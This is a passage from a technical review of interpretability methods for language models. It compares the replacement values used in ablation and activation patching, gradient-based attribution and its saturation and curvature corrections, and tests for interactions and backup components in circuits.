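where x′ is the baseline. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. With baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (t, t), both gradients equal t, and each input scores one half. With baseline (0, 1), the path runs through (t, 1). The gradient for x₁ is then 1 all the way, so x₁ scores 1, while x₂ never moves and scores 0. Both lists sum to 1, as completeness requires.

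The removal effects change too. Setting x₂ to 0 destroys the output, but setting it to 1 changes nothing because x₂ is already 1. The experiment with that baseline never removed x₂, so the score of 0 does not mean that x₂ is unimportant.

### What each replacement value measures

| Replacement | What the component outputs | Question it answers | False result it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | What happens if someone deletes the component? | It looks like a carrier of information because later layers relied on its usual, constant output |
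| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts | Does the behavior depend on how its output varies among those prompts? | It looks irrelevant because it drives the behavior equally on all of them |
| Random resampling | Its activation on another prompt, drawn at random | Does the behavior survive unrelated information? | Wrong information does damage that the experimenter blames on missing information |
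| Matched counterfactual | Its activation on a prompt that differs in one respect | Does it carry that difference? | It looks irrelevant because it treats both prompts alike |
| Added noise | Its own activation plus random noise | How sensitive is the behavior to errors here? | It looks unimportant because later layers can still read the signal through the noise |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage | How well could the model do without its information about the prompt? | It looks dispensable although deleting it would break the behavior |

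Much of the disagreement arises because zeroing measures a component's whole contribution, while substituting its counterfactual or mean value measures only how much that contribution varies. Suppose a component adds 6 to the logit difference on one prompt, 4 on the matched counterfactual and 5 on average, and affects no later component. Zeroing it lowers the logit difference by 6, substituting its counterfactual value lowers it by 2, and substituting its mean lowers it by 1. If the component instead added 1 on the first prompt and −5 on the counterfactual, zeroing would lower the logit difference by 1 and the counterfactual value would lower it by 6.

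Mean ablation can miss a head that causes a behavior like refusal if the experimenter averages the head's activation over harmful prompts only. If the head pushes toward refusal on all of those prompts, its mean activation does too, so replacing the activation with the mean will have almost no effect, even if deleting the head would stop the refusals. Averaging over harmless prompts instead avoids this problem.

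A mean can also be a value that no prompt produces, such as a point halfway between "the name is Mary" and "the name is John". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but still uses mean ablation. Early circuits in that project had much more trouble passing a stricter test that resampled activations from the training data, and the paper argues that little is lost by using mean ablation instead.

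Resampling and counterfactual replacements insert information as well as removing it, and wrong information can do more damage than none. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the first MLP block's output at the last position with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival. "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the predictions. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, the mean squared change in the logit difference was 2.31 times as large when this block's output was swapped as when it was zeroed. The block ranked ninth of 24 by zero ablation, but first by swap damage minus zero damage. On indirect object identification, zeroing the block did more damage than swapping its output.

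### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement itself does, either by making the model respond as if to a different prompt or by contradicting what other components carry. They want to measure deletion alone, so they replace the component with the constant

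a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(X with the component set to a), M(X)) ],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction and L measures how far the altered prediction departs from it. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than a*, the best constant. Such a replacement is either a fixed constant or one drawn at random, and the average loss over random draws cannot be lower than the loss from a*. Because a* also carries no information about the prompt, Li and Janson conclude that any loss above this minimum is spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification.

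| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing the median component came from spoofing. They treat the 0.907 correlation as evidence for their method, because a counterfactual that shares most of the prompt's words should cause little conflict. But the correlation only shows that the two measures agree, and neither was checked independently.

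Optimal ablation also showed more clearly where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, recalls facts. The experimenters corrupted the subject of a sentence, then restored the clean activations at the last position, five attention layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, no group of layers recovered more than 20.2% of the lost probability. When they used an optimal constant instead, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, and the average for groups centered on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

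*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, found that circuits chosen with counterfactual replacement did better than those chosen with mean or optimal replacement, which scored about the same. For GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the average distance from the full model's behavior was 0.03 with counterfactuals, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. This comparison gave counterfactuals an advantage because the benchmark also used them to evaluate the circuits. *MIB* also learned the optimal constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learn the two together. On a model built to contain a known circuit, the benchmark tested whether the scores picked out the right connections. Means (0.78) and optimal constants (0.77) did slightly better on this test than counterfactuals (0.73).

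For someone editing a model to remove a behavior, optimal ablation is most useful for testing whether any constant can preserve the behavior once a component is removed. If the model loses the behavior even with the best constant, no other constant will preserve it better on those prompts, by the same measure of loss. If the behavior survives, deleting the component may still stop it, but someone could restore it by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can mislead when every test prompt calls for the same response, because the best constant may simply produce that response.

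### How far rankings move

The deletion test is a standard way to compare attribution methods for images. It replaces pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and records how fast the classifier's score for the correct class falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran it on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, and partly scrambled versions of the image. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, so an author could choose a replacement that favored a preferred method.

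Even in a linear model, the choice of replacement can change which input matters more. Suppose a model has weights of 3 and 1 and the inputs are 1 and 5. Zeroing each input in turn changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second input matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first input matters more. Zeroing therefore favors attribution methods that multiply the gradient by the input, while added noise favors methods that use the gradient alone.

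The reverse test, insertion, starts from a fully replaced image and restores the top pixels first. It gave steadier rankings, but only because methods got 80% of their score while the image was still far from anything in the training data. None of the existing replacements both removed information well and kept the image natural. The classifier even assigned confident classes to images made entirely of replacement values. An editor can run the equivalent check on a language model by measuring v(∅), the behavior when every component is replaced. If the behavior remains, the replacement is a bad choice.

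The choice of replacement also changes how circuits rank. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many variants of published circuits by swapping some connections for others while keeping the size fixed. They then compared circuits in pairs and counted an error when the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the intact model's answers on new prompts. On a task that requires completing a year with a later one, the error rate between variants was 4.4% under resampling, 6.2% under mean replacement and 53.4% under zero replacement, which is no better than chance. Zero replacement did better than mean replacement when they compared variants with the published circuit for indirect object identification, with an error rate of 3.9% against 33.9%. Geng and colleagues counted the reproduced answers under resampling, which gives resampling an advantage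 in all these figures.

A circuit can fail completely when the replacement changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that circuits for completing Python documentation in two models worked with counterfactual replacement but scored 0.00 under mean ablation. A similar circuit in a third model still scored 0.92 under mean ablation.

Other results hold up when the replacement changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model pick up "off-by-one addition" from examples in which every sum is one too high. Zero, mean and prompt-specific replacement all cut accuracy on the altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tried eight replacements on fixed sets of heads that influence how a model responds to counts of symbols. Under the least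 effective replacement, removal still eliminated between 52% and 81% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols. The heads therefore mattered under every replacement, but for each symbol order the lowest figure was below the researchers' 85% threshold for strong removal.

Some disagreement arises because the replacement puts the network in a state that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If natural activations fill a disk, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can produce a point outside the disk, up to √2 times the radius from the center. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses.

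Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test whether they could be detected. On one of the two tasks, the distance between the replaced activation and its nearest natural neighbor detected them worse than chance, so a natural-looking replacement is not necessarily safe. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unusual activity. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where an optimizer searched for a direction that worked but was not allowed to use the directions the model normally uses. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that works, so it may carry some of the same risk, though Liu and Chen did not test it.

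### Patching and ablating the same circuit

Researchers often find components by patching and then propose to delete them. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared the two operations on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five pairs of indirect-object prompts, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLP blocks for the six whose clean activations best restored the right answer in the corrupted run, then zeroed those six.

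| Names in the prompts | Recovery by patching | Difference between the prompts left after zeroing | Gap between patching and ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.678 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.546 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.852 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | 0.224 |

The Anna and Mike circuit is the clearest cautionary example. Patching its six components completely restored the behavior, but zeroing them left 76% of the difference between the model's responses to the two prompts.

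A companion paper, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), explains why patching and ablation can give different results even when components' contributions are additive. Patching shifts the output by the difference between a component's contributions on the two prompts, while ablation removes its contribution on one prompt, so neither effect bounds the other. Suppose the output is −1, its sign determines the answer, and each of several components contributes −0.5 on this prompt and +1 on the other. Patching any one of them raises the output to 0.5 and flips the answer, while zeroing it raises the output only to −0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged.

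Five prompt pairs, one model and one task are too few to show how large the gap usually is, and Khemais calls the results mixed. The search also selected components for their patching effect, which inflates the patching figures. The two operations differ in direction as well as in replacement value, since the patching was denoising and the zeroing removed components from the clean run. Noising the same six components in the clean run would separate the effect of direction from the effect of replacement value.

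### Matching the score to the edit

The working rule is to score components with the same intervention that the edit will perform, then repeat the measurement with a second replacement value. Deleting a component's output weights corresponds to zero ablation, and Khemais notes that for a single component the two give identical activations throughout the network. Deleting the weights and adding the component's average output as a fixed vector corresponds to mean ablation. Resampling and counterfactual replacement don't correspond to any permanent deletion, because a deployed model has no second prompt to copy activations from. If the edit retrains the component, no replacement value matches it exactly, so the editor has to measure the retrained model.

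Scoring components with the same intervention used in the final test makes each score relevant, but it does not make the scores additive. Guo and colleagues kept only two of GPT-2 small's 24 blocks and zeroed the rest. Keeping the two blocks with the highest zero-ablation scores preserved 57.4% accuracy on factual recall, while ranking blocks by the damage from swapping them minus the damage from zeroing them, and keeping the top two, preserved 70.0%.

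The second replacement value should be of a different kind from the first. For example, Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments using mean values instead of zeros. Two values are still a small sample of the possible replacements, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resampling as arbitrary points on a single scale.

If two replacements give different results, the one that matches the planned edit predicts whether the edit will remove the behavior, and the other helps explain why. When zeroing a component has a large effect but substituting its mean output has a small one, the behavior depends on the constant part of that output. Deleting the component will remove the behavior on the tested prompts, but a little retraining could supply the missing constant and bring the behavior back. When zeroing has a large effect but substituting the output from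 a matched counterfactual prompt has a small one, the component provides something both prompts need. This may be general processing, so damage to other tasks is likely. A large counterfactual effect with a small zeroing effect is the pattern most likely to mislead someone who found the component by patching, because wrong information in the component can change the answer even though the model can produce the behavior without it.

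## Checking gradient-based scores for saturation and curvature

Once an experimenter has chosen replacement values, finding every leave-one-out score takes one run of the model per component. That is quick for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model processing a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradients offer a shortcut because a single backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers, gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation at once.

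Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, turns these slopes into estimates of removal effects. Let M(a) be the measured behavior as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt and the rest of the model fixed. Replacing a with a + δ changes the behavior by

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Activation patching measures this change directly, and the leave-one-out score is −Δ. If M were a straight line between the two values, its slope at a would be enough to predict the change. Attribution patching treats it as one:

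Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

One run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass give δ and the gradient for every component. For zero ablation, δ is −a. The estimate is wrong to the extent that M curves between a and a + δ.

### False zeros and false promises

The simplest failure occurs where a function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 it is saturated, meaning its slope is zero, so attribution patching predicts that replacing x with 0 will change nothing, but the replacement lowers the output from 1 to 0.

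Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope along the path from the baseline to the actual value. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the true effect of removal.

Integrated gradients can fail to predict the effect of removing an input when two inputs saturate a function together. Let f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the path from the baseline, f rises to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat, so each input scores 0.5. But removing either input leaves the output at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. The ordinary gradient is zero for both inputs, which correctly predicts the single removals. The product x₁ × x₂ gets the same integrated gradients scores at this point and baseline, although removing either input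 reduces its output to 0. Completeness ensures that the scores add up to the total change in output, which avoids scoring both inputs zero, but an input's share of that total may not equal the effect of removing it.

Completeness doesn't prevent every false zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, which they call the critical variable, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The score for x₂ is zero, yet setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

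These errors arise because all the inputs move together. An alternative is to move only one component from its replacement value to its actual value while the others keep their normal activations. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the slope is then zero along the whole path, and the score is correctly 0. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that with enough steps this version recovers each component's exact patching effect. But it takes too much compute to be useful. Ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching the heads directly takes 1,024 forward passes.

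### What singles out the straight path

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, but any other path also gives scores that sum to the total. If γ(t) traces such a path as t goes from 0 to 1, input i scores

∫ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(t)) × γ_i′(t) dt.

For min(1, x₁ + x₂), a path that raises x₁ first and x₂ second gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The opposite order swaps the scores, and averaging each input's scores over the two orders gives the Shapley values.

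Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight path by claiming that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the null-player axiom. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Later work showed that both claims are false as stated.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traced the first error to a theorem borrowed from cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can rise or fall, and without those restrictions, scores computed along a path that doubles back also satisfy all four conditions. For example, suppose the function is x₁ × x₂ and the path circles the unit square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0),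 then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2, although raising either input never lowers the output. The paper repaired the claim by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores when no move toward the input lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy all five conditions are exactly the averages over paths that never double back, which include the Shapley value.

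The second claim failed because the symmetry condition applies only when the two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. A path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others, as Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that one more condition is enough to single out the straight line among paths that never double back. The condition is that changing an input's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores. The corrected theorems are a reason to prefer integrated gradients for dividing the total along a single path, but none of their conditions concerns removal.

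### Saturated attention

Attention is a common source of saturation in language models. An attention head computes a score a_j for each position it can read from, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights s_j = exp(a_j) / Σ exp(a_k), which sum to 1. If only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Suppose one position's score is 5 above the level that would give it half the attention, so its weight is 0.993. If patching moved the score to 5 below that level, the weight would fall by 0.99. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the starting point, 0.0066, by the 10-point drop in the score, so it predicts a fall of only 0.07.

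Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, the vectors whose products are the attention scores. Their corrected method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

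AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If a component raises the behavior by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect reduction is 10% too large, at 0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01. To reduce this problem, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation is usually specific to a prompt.

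Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter, then patch the top candidates to measure their real effects. This reveals which estimates were inflated, but not which components the filter missed, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. The bound assumes that effects roughly add, so it is least reliable when components can compensate for one another.

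*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied integrated gradients to the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. The paper's method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps and averages the gradients over the blends. On six tasks, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from ordinary attribution patching of connections. Circuits built from exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. EAP-IG changes the whole prompt at once, so its scores mix a connection's own effect with its interactions.

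A flat slope in attention can also be an accurate report of redundancy. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. Lowering one attention score shifts weight to the other position, and the output stays the same. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and derive the gradient that explains it:

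∂M/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k), where g_k = ∂M/∂s_k.

If every position that receives substantial attention contributes equally, the differences g_j − g_k vanish and so does the gradient, even if the behavior depends heavily on those positions as a group. Edin and colleagues found 65 to 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, GIM, is designed to estimate the joint effect instead. During the backward pass, it recomputes the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which spreads attention over more positions, so the differences no longer all vanish. It also treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as fixed, because otherwise removing one component amplifies the others. It also halves gradients through products. For example, if a query of 12 and a key of 15 are both proportional to the same input, zeroing that input reduces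 their product by 180, but the uncorrected gradient predicts a reduction of 360.

The *MIB* benchmark measures how much of a model's behavior circuits of various sizes can preserve. On this measure, GIM averaged 2.13 and the best version of EAP-IG averaged 1.56. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that suppress the behavior. On the benchmark's other measure, distance from the full model's behavior, the two methods were about equal. GIM assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge may be false for some inputs and models. If someone editing the model plans to remove only one of two redundant components, the ordinary gradient is the better guide.

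### The Hessian correction

AtP\* and GIM modify particular operations in the network. Zhang and Wang instead ask how large the error of attribution patching is in general, using the next term of the Taylor expansion:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation, so the first term measures curvature in the direction of the replacement. If H changes at a rate of at most L₃ between the original activation and its replacement, the remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Differentiating the gradient in the direction δ gives Hδ without building the full matrix, so the calculation for one component takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

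Correcting a gradient-based score for curvature requires the curvature of the whole network downstream of the component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is easy to calculate, but in three model families the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving them uncorrected.

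Dividing the curvature term by the original estimate gives a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

An R near 0 means the estimate is trustworthy if the remainder is small, and an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example above, R is 4.9, a clear warning that the estimate may be wrong. The correction raises the predicted fall from 0.07 to 0.39, still far from the true 0.99. For such large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the replacement into K smaller steps and correct at each one, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². With five steps, the predicted fall in the example is 0.99.

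No correction calculated at a single point can fix complete saturation. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope and the curvature are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Zhang and Wang set R to infinity whenever the estimate is exactly zero, which would flag this case for a multi-step correction or a direct measurement.

They combine these tools in a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix. They screen all the components with attribution patching, use R to flag the doubtful ones, and apply the Hessian correction only to the flagged estimates. On GPT-2, they report, this captured 97% of the benefit of correcting every estimate with 28% of the computation. The saving is hard to understand for the one-step correction, because R already contains it. Anyone who has calculated R for every component can correct every estimate with no extra computation, so flagging should save computation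 only when the fix is a multi-step correction or an actual patching run.

R catches most bad estimates but raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2 small, R correctly flagged head 11 in layer 4, which helps detect the repeated name in the indirect object task. This head ranks seventh of 144 by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

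The main evaluation covered five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest measured effects and averaged the error of their estimates, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
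| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |

The paper reports reducing error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a figure that comes from the indirect object task. On factual recall in the same model, error fell by only 8%, and the remaining error was almost half the range of true effects. Curvature along each head's own path may not explain the remaining error, because integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, which should approach the exact answer, still had errors of 32% to 64% on factual recall in three smaller models. Someone editing a model to remove knowledge therefore has reason to be more cautious about gradient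 scores than the 82% figure alone would imply.

One-step correction can also make estimates worse, as it did for Pythia-410M, where the replacement was so large that the correction overshot. GIM's high errors count less against it because Zhang and Wang compared every method with the effect of patching one head alone, while GIM is designed to estimate joint effects.

### Spending a few exact measurements

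One can measure the effects of some components exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates, without calculating curvature. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many estimates on a single prompt are wrong in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of components and adds the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

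With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. It also had lower errors than the one-step and multi-step Hessian corrections at the settings tested. But measuring only the largest estimates also found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so an editor who only needs a shortlist can patch the top candidates and skip the correction.

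Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each head's typical error from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two models, but raised it by 52% on the indirect object task in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. The increase was probably because the method had measured a head mainly on prompts where the head's estimate was large, and errors on those prompts were not typical.

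### Interactions outside the correction

All of these corrections except GIM aim at more accurate effects for single components, whereas a deletion usually removes several at once. To second order, replacing every component in a set T changes the behavior by

Σ (Δ̂_i + ½ δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i) + Σ δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j.

The first sum, over the components in T, contains everything the Hessian correction estimates. The second, over the pairs in T, contains the interactions between components, which the correction leaves out. Zhang and Wang state this omission and note that the interaction terms don't affect the ranking of components by their separate effects. The number of Hessian products needed to calculate all the interactions grows with the square of the number of components.

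The omitted cross terms can account for the entire effect. Let f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where either input alone gives an output of 1. Both slopes are zero, and so is each input's own curvature. Attribution patching therefore correctly predicts no loss from removing either input alone, and the Hessian correction is zero. Removing both inputs reduces the output to 0, and the whole loss comes from the cross term, H₁₂ = −1.

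A score can also include cross terms without the user noticing. Zhang and Wang describe a faster calculation that multiplies the Hessian by the changes in all components at once, then takes each component's part of the result. Taken literally, this gives component i the correction ½ Σ_j δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, which is its own curvature term plus half of its interaction with every other component. Adding this correction to the first-order estimate gives the component's Shapley value to second order, not its leave-one-out score.

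## Testing whether removal effects add up, and finding backups

An experimenter can measure the interactions that gradient corrections leave out by removing components together. For two components a and b, the test takes three removals with the same prompts, replacement value and measure of behavior: a alone, b alone, and both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

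I(a, b) = D({a, b}) − D({a}) − D({b}).

If I is zero, the effects add. Suppose the behavior has strength 1. If either component is enough to produce it, removing one does nothing and removing both eliminates the behavior, so I is 1 − 0 = 1. A positive I suggests that the components are substitutes. If the behavior needs both components, removing either one or both has an effect of 1, so I is 1 − 2 = −1. A negative I suggests that they are complements, which is consistent with the inequalities that bound Shapley scores.

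D({a, b}) − D({a}) is the loss from removing b when a is already gone. So I is also how much removing a increases the effect of removing b, which makes it useful for finding backups.

For a larger set T, we can compare D(T) with the sum of the leave-one-out scores of the components in T. This takes only one more run per prompt, but a difference near zero is weaker evidence that the components don't interact than it would be for a pair, because the effects of substitutes and complements in T can cancel out. Testing every pair avoids that problem but takes many more runs, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs.

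Whether removal effects add up also depends on how behavior is measured. Suppose accuracy stays at 100% until the logit difference has fallen by 3, and two heads each contribute 2 to that difference. Removing either head leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both sharply reduces it. The heads look like substitutes when measured by accuracy, even though their effects on the logit difference add exactly.

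### Two rocks and one bottle

Substitutes are an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalized in 1973, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it, so by this test the breakage depended on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had missed.

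Removing one component at a time is the same test, so it can miss the same causes. Mueller gives the example of two neurons that can each nearly saturate a third. Removing either one alone barely changes the third, so a search over single components discards both. Redundancy of some kind is common in neural networks, since engineers can prune them heavily without much loss of performance. Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others, in which case the search would keep missing causes of the same kinds of behavior. This would be a problem even for someone willing to miss a few causes because there are so many components to search.

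If preemption hides a backup, the experimenter will find it by removing the active component and testing the remaining components again. With overdetermination, no single component stands out as the one to remove first, so the experimenter may have to search over sets of components.

Mueller also writes that in preemption, removing a single component identifies the active component and misses only the backup. This fails in the rock-throwing example, because the bottle breaks even without Suzy's throw. It holds in a network when the backup replaces only part of the removed component's effect. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of several causes usually add up, so that each cause has some measurable effect by itself. There were already examples of preemption, including GPT-2's backup heads.

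### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these patterns as logic gates, in which several senders feed one receiver. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each sender contributes its own share. The paper's proofs assume that the receiver feeds directly into the output.

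| Gate | Senders that noising finds, one at a time | Senders that denoising finds, one at a time | Senders to keep for the full behavior | Senders to remove to abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | None | All | Any one |
| OR | None | All | Any one | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

The last two columns show why the smallest faithful circuit differs from the smallest set whose removal abolishes the behavior. Suppose the behavior is the sum of two gates worth 1 each, an AND gate fed by A1 and A2 and an OR gate fed by A3 and A4. The smallest set that preserves the behavior is A1, A2 and either A3 or A4. The smallest set whose removal abolishes it is A3, A4 and either A1 or A2, so no set can be both.

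Ranking components by leave-one-out score picks the wrong ones to delete here. A1 and A2 score 1 each, while A3 and A4 score 0. Removing both A1 and A2 still leaves half of the behavior, because removing either one already turns off the AND gate, and the OR gate is unaffected.

Automated circuit searches have the same problem. A common method removes connections one by one and restores any whose loss damages the behavior. At an OR gate, it removes the first sender's connection without damage, then keeps the second's because removing both would damage the behavior. The resulting circuit contains only one of the senders, and the search order determines which. Deleting that circuit from the model leaves the other sender in place, where it can still produce the behavior.

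Chen and colleagues therefore search with both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only when the two searches return circuits of about the same size, because otherwise some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND or OR. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, they compared the combined circuits with noising circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits did noticeably more damage than removing the noising circuits, but keeping either kind preserved the behavior about equally well. In the indirect object circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same known function, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

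### The interaction inside a patching score

Gates are all or nothing, whereas most effects in a language model are partial. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the partial case. Let Y₁₁ be the behavior when both a component and the rest of the model receive clean activations, and Y₀₀ the behavior when both are corrupted. Y₁₀ is the behavior when only the component is corrupted, and Y₀₁ when only the component is clean. Then

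noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀,
denoising effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀,
interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

Every noising score is thus a denoising score plus an interaction between the component and the information that flows around it. The residual stream guarantees that such a bypass exists. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when the rest of the model is working normally, which is a sign of redundancy. (Redundancy makes I positive, because I compares effects before and after another part goes missing.)

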